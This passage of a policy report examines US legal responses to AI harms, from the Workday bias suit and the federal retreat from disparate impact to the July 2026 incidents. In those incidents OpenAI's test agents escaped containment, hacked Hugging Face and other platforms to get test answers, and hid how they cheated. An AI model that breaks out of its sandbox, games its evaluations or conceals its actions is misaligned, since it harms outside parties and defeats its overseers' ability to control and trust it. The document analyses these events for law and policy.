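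In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco got around this problem by letting his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, Labor and Employment Law Insights reported. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. Under the agent theory, a company that rejects applicants for employers may be liable for the results. This is one of the few rulings in the record that could make a developer directly liable under a law written long before its product existed.

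On 16 May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) put their number in the millions. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at that stage, so the ruling does not mean that the software discriminates. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had read the law that way, but HR Dive reported that the San Francisco court refused to dismiss the claims. In June, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law go forward.

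Mobley could still lose. An appeals court may side with Workday on applicants, and the age law lets a company defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, as Title VII requires. More than three years after he sued, the trial court had not ruled whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### The federal retreat

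The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's first attempts to end the case, citing its own guidance on software and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the agency later deleted that guidance. The EEOC took down its AI guidance in January 2025, within days of Trump's return to office. In May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders still had to explain refusals because the statute itself requires it.

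A bigger change came on 23 April 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14281. He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any law, and to reassess pending cases that relied on the theory. The EEOC planned to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of that September. The complainants could still sue, but they would have to find a lawyer and pay for the statistical analysis themselves, which is a serious obstacle for someone who knows only that she was rejected by software.

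Agencies then began changing their rules. In November 2025 the CFPB moved to remove disparate impact from its credit-discrimination regulation. The Justice Department repealed similar provisions for recipients of its funding in December, and the housing department moved against its own disparate-impact rule in January 2026. The EEOC followed with a plan to rescind the four-fifths rule.

The effect of these changes depends on the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so tenants can still bring a case like the one against SafeRent. Credit applicants are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, and the CFPB's regulation had been one of the main reasons to think it does.

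### States, parents and chatbots

Massachusetts is an example of a state stepping in. In April 2024, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell issued her own version of the federal agencies' statement, advising companies that the state's existing laws covered AI. In July 2025, less than three months after Trump's order, she announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest.

Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, so two graduates with the same income and credit history could get different results. According to Campbell, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and alleged that Earnest had given people inaccurate reasons for refusals. The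 lender agreed to test its models, set up a system to oversee them and report to her office. Campbell relied on the state's general consumer-protection law as well as federal and state lending law, so a federal retreat could not end the whole case.

Republican attorneys general have used the same kind of law. In September 2024 Ken Paxton of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. Paxton alleged the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures.

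State enforcement fills only part of the gap. An attorney general normally acts for the people of one state, and an office with few technical staff may never examine a lender's model. In his April 2025 order, Trump also told the Justice Department to consider whether federal law preempts state rules on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can seek compensation nationwide, as Mobley's case shows, but getting access to the model is still a problem.

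Ferguson's FTC has been more willing to act where children are at risk. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from keeping users engaged. These chatbots are designed to act like a friend or confidant. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, which lets it examine a product before it has evidence for a case. It cannot order changes through the study alone.

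Parents had already gone to court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether ordinary product-liability law covers a chatbot's design.

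## The case for AI-specific statutes, and the test of the 2026 break-ins

Most of the companies that enforcers have pursued since 2023 were selling a product or using one on the public. In July 2026, by contrast, the damage came from an internal experiment at OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that should have been isolated. Its agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that about 700 of some 10,000 agents took part (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

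The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test and had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion days later from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its model Claude hacked into outside systems, and Google confirmed that its Gemini had hacked other companies, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting.

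Citing these incidents, supporters of AI-specific statutes argue that hacking law requires an intent nobody had, that officials learn of incidents late, that damages cannot undo a disaster, and that nobody has clear power to stop a dangerous model.

### A hacking law that needs a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something like a confession. But no employee told the agents to attack anyone. Johnson (2026) noted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard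 Bailey, who once headed a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Prosecutors who alleged recklessness would still have to prove intentional access, because the Act's offence of recklessly damaging a computer also requires it.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagreed, telling Johnson that the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance but that nobody can after several incidents. This is a better argument for recklessness than for knowledge. A developer that has read about the July break-ins knows that agents sometimes break out, but not that a given test will end inside a particular company's servers.

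Evidence about what OpenAI's staff saw could change that. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Staff may have known about unauthorised access if they ignored the signs, but were at most careless if they missed them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is testing a different hacking law. On 29 September it sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices, alleging that the company broke the state's computer-crime statute. That statute also covers anyone who knowingly "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission, so LASST does not need to show that an employee did the hacking. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its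 agents." LASST also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

LASST cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). So a prominent attempt to apply an older hacking law to AI agents relies partly on an AI-specific statute. The new law only removes a defence, though, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

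LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the break-in. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, but it has not sued. Its chief executive cited a lack of resources and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power instead. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

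Ferguson's view that an agent is a tool whose user answers for it also implies that OpenAI is responsible, since it both built and ran the agents. But he was describing a tool that follows instructions, and OpenAI had tried to confine these agents. When an owner loses control of a tool, the usual legal question is whether the owner was careless, which is the basis of a negligence claim rather than a hacking charge.

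Intent is therefore mainly an obstacle to criminal charges. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told *MIT Technology Review* that there were plausible grounds for a negligence claim over OpenAI's weak isolation and monitoring. A plaintiff would not have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone.

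Ohm agrees that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law may apply, but he wants legislation because he expects years of confusing case law without it. He urged Congress to consider strict liability for developers whose AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took every precaution.

### What officials can find out

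OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in itself, on 21 July. In May, its agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers, but OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found out. It probably had no legal duty to disclose these incidents, because data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, and in July that was Hugging Face.

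States had already passed AI-specific statutes that might have filled this gap. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Newsroom America, these are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception test fits better, since Painter testified that the agents spent days hiding how they had cheated. But the test is met only if this deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and under these laws the company is the first to judge whether it did.

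Investigators can use older powers to demand information. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency also planned to make executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC had opened its investigation before the July break-in, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Yet the subpoenas went out three months after the break-in, and the agency was looking for violations of consumer-protection law, which legislators wrote to catch companies that cheat their customers.

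In response to a California subpoena, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. Investigators therefore learned of more than 50 further incidents without relying on an AI-specific reporting duty, but they got little detail. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

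OpenAI denies being secretive. A spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that California was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. But the independent researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had limited access and time, and OpenAI kept the final say over what they published.

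A reporting law with a lower threshold would have helped. A requirement to report any unauthorised entry into an outside computer within three days of discovering it would have covered both the July break-in and the May incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did tell the European Union's AI regulator about July, but questions how reliably the EU's law requires such reports. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. Unless a statute backs that demand, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

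The state thresholds are high partly because of lobbying. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required broader incident reporting, annual audits and a way to shut models down. Legislators later passed a narrower law. The gaps are therefore a reason to draft better statutes, but the industry will lobby Congress too.

### Decisions that applicants cannot see

Civil-rights advocates also argue for AI-specific statutes because rejected applicants can't challenge a decision without knowing whether and how software influenced it. Wendy Pincus exposed iTutorGroup's age limit by applying twice with different birth dates, but a single test like that would reveal much less about a model that weighs hundreds of details.

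Colorado's 2024 act was an attempt to solve this. It covered important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the impact of their systems and tell people when AI was helping to decide about them. After refusing someone, they had to give that person reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human.

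The version that replaced it in May 2026 drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It still requires documentation for deployers, notices, explanations after an adverse decision, and human review. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

What remains is close to the duty lenders already have under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, extended to employers and landlords. A state could apply that duty to every refusal, whether a person or a program made it, without an AI-specific statute. The impact assessments are harder to replace, because they would have made deployers look for patterns of discrimination before anyone sued.

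### Paying after the harm

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage by making them pay for what they cause. But it cannot compensate people who are killed, and it deters too little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

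Liability is weak after a near miss for the opposite reason. Courts base damages on the harm a company did, even if it narrowly avoided doing more. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots". The July break-in revealed a serious danger but did limited damage, so a court would probably award Hugging Face a modest sum.

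Civil penalties can partly make up for this. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. To get that larger amount, California would have to prove that OpenAI's statements about safety deceived those users, not merely that its agents escaped.

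Courts can also act before further harm occurs. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category covering interference with rights the public shares, and wants a judge to order changes. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked in September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. On 12 November, advocacy groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, LAist reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

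No court appears to have granted any of these requests. A judge is more likely to order better isolation and monitoring than to order a halt to AI development, because the first order can be tied to specific failures in July. Even then, the judge would have to decide the technical requirements by weighing testimony from opposing experts, and the order would bind only the defendants.

### Who can stop a model

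No general federal statute requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up voluntary national-security reviews and ruled out mandatory licensing.

Officials have some older powers to restrict a model. The same month, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills described this as the first direct use of export controls on a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But export law mainly covers transfers to foreigners, and does not generally stop a company from training a model or using it domestically. The FTC can ask a judge to halt a practice, as it did with the online-store schemes in 2024, but it first needs evidence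 that the company is probably breaking the law. Under a licensing system, the developer would instead have to show that its model was safe enough.

Even a licence to release would not have prevented the July break-in, because the models were experimental and the agents escaped during a test. Rules that apply only at release come too late for a model that is dangerous in the laboratory. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to address this by adding requirements on containing models to the House bill. Hobbhahn also recommended independent evaluation throughout development.

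Opponents worry that such rules would slow American companies and help China. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at the hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. Neither point establishes how much a containment rule would slow American companies, but better isolation during tests would probably delay a developer far less than a pause in development.

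### The remedies before Congress

The main proposals differ over whether to make developers plan for danger, let officials block a release, or make companies pay. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, lead sponsors of the later FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) set out the terms of a Senate draft that Reuters had reported. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Senator Josh Hawley's plan.

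| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcement | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | Large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Penalties of up to $1 million a day; state attorneys general could enforce the standards | Preempts laws specifically regulating model development for three years | The sponsors' FRONTIER Act followed as H.R. 9925; Trahan offered a revision in November |
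| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government could block a release; the company could go to court | Overrides state AI laws | No published text as of mid-September |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers avoid reckless design; users avoid reckless deployment | Civil suits and criminal prosecution | No override reported | In the Senate since about 1 October |

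The June draft would have applied most naturally to the July break-ins, because it would have required developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. It defines catastrophic risk using the state laws' thresholds of more than 50 people killed or injured or over $1 billion in damage. But it would require developers to plan for a foreseeable risk of such harm, while the state reporting duties mostly begin after the harm has happened. The draft's weakness is that a developer may publish a poor plan. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the act could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

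The Senate draft would give officials the strongest power, but that power covers releases and would not have stopped OpenAI's test. The duty of care might have, if the final text covered dangers during development. Senator Ted Cruz has described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats, so the duty might not cover a break-in at a software platform. The negotiators also disagree over who should run the safety tests.

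The bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy deals most directly with the intent problem. It would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A recklessness standard would suit Kajunju's argument, because a company that knows agents have escaped before and still tests them in a weak environment is taking a known risk. But a prosecutor or plaintiff would still act after the harm. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.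 That power could cover a model still in the laboratory, if officials knew of the danger in time.

Preemption may decide whether the first two proposals strengthen or weaken the law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn today's minimum standards into a federal ceiling. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive the draft, because nuisance and unfair-competition law do not specifically regulate AI development. Colorado's notices to applicants should also survive, since the draft leaves laws on the use of AI alone. But the draft would probably preempt a state law that required developers to report every break-in.

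None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
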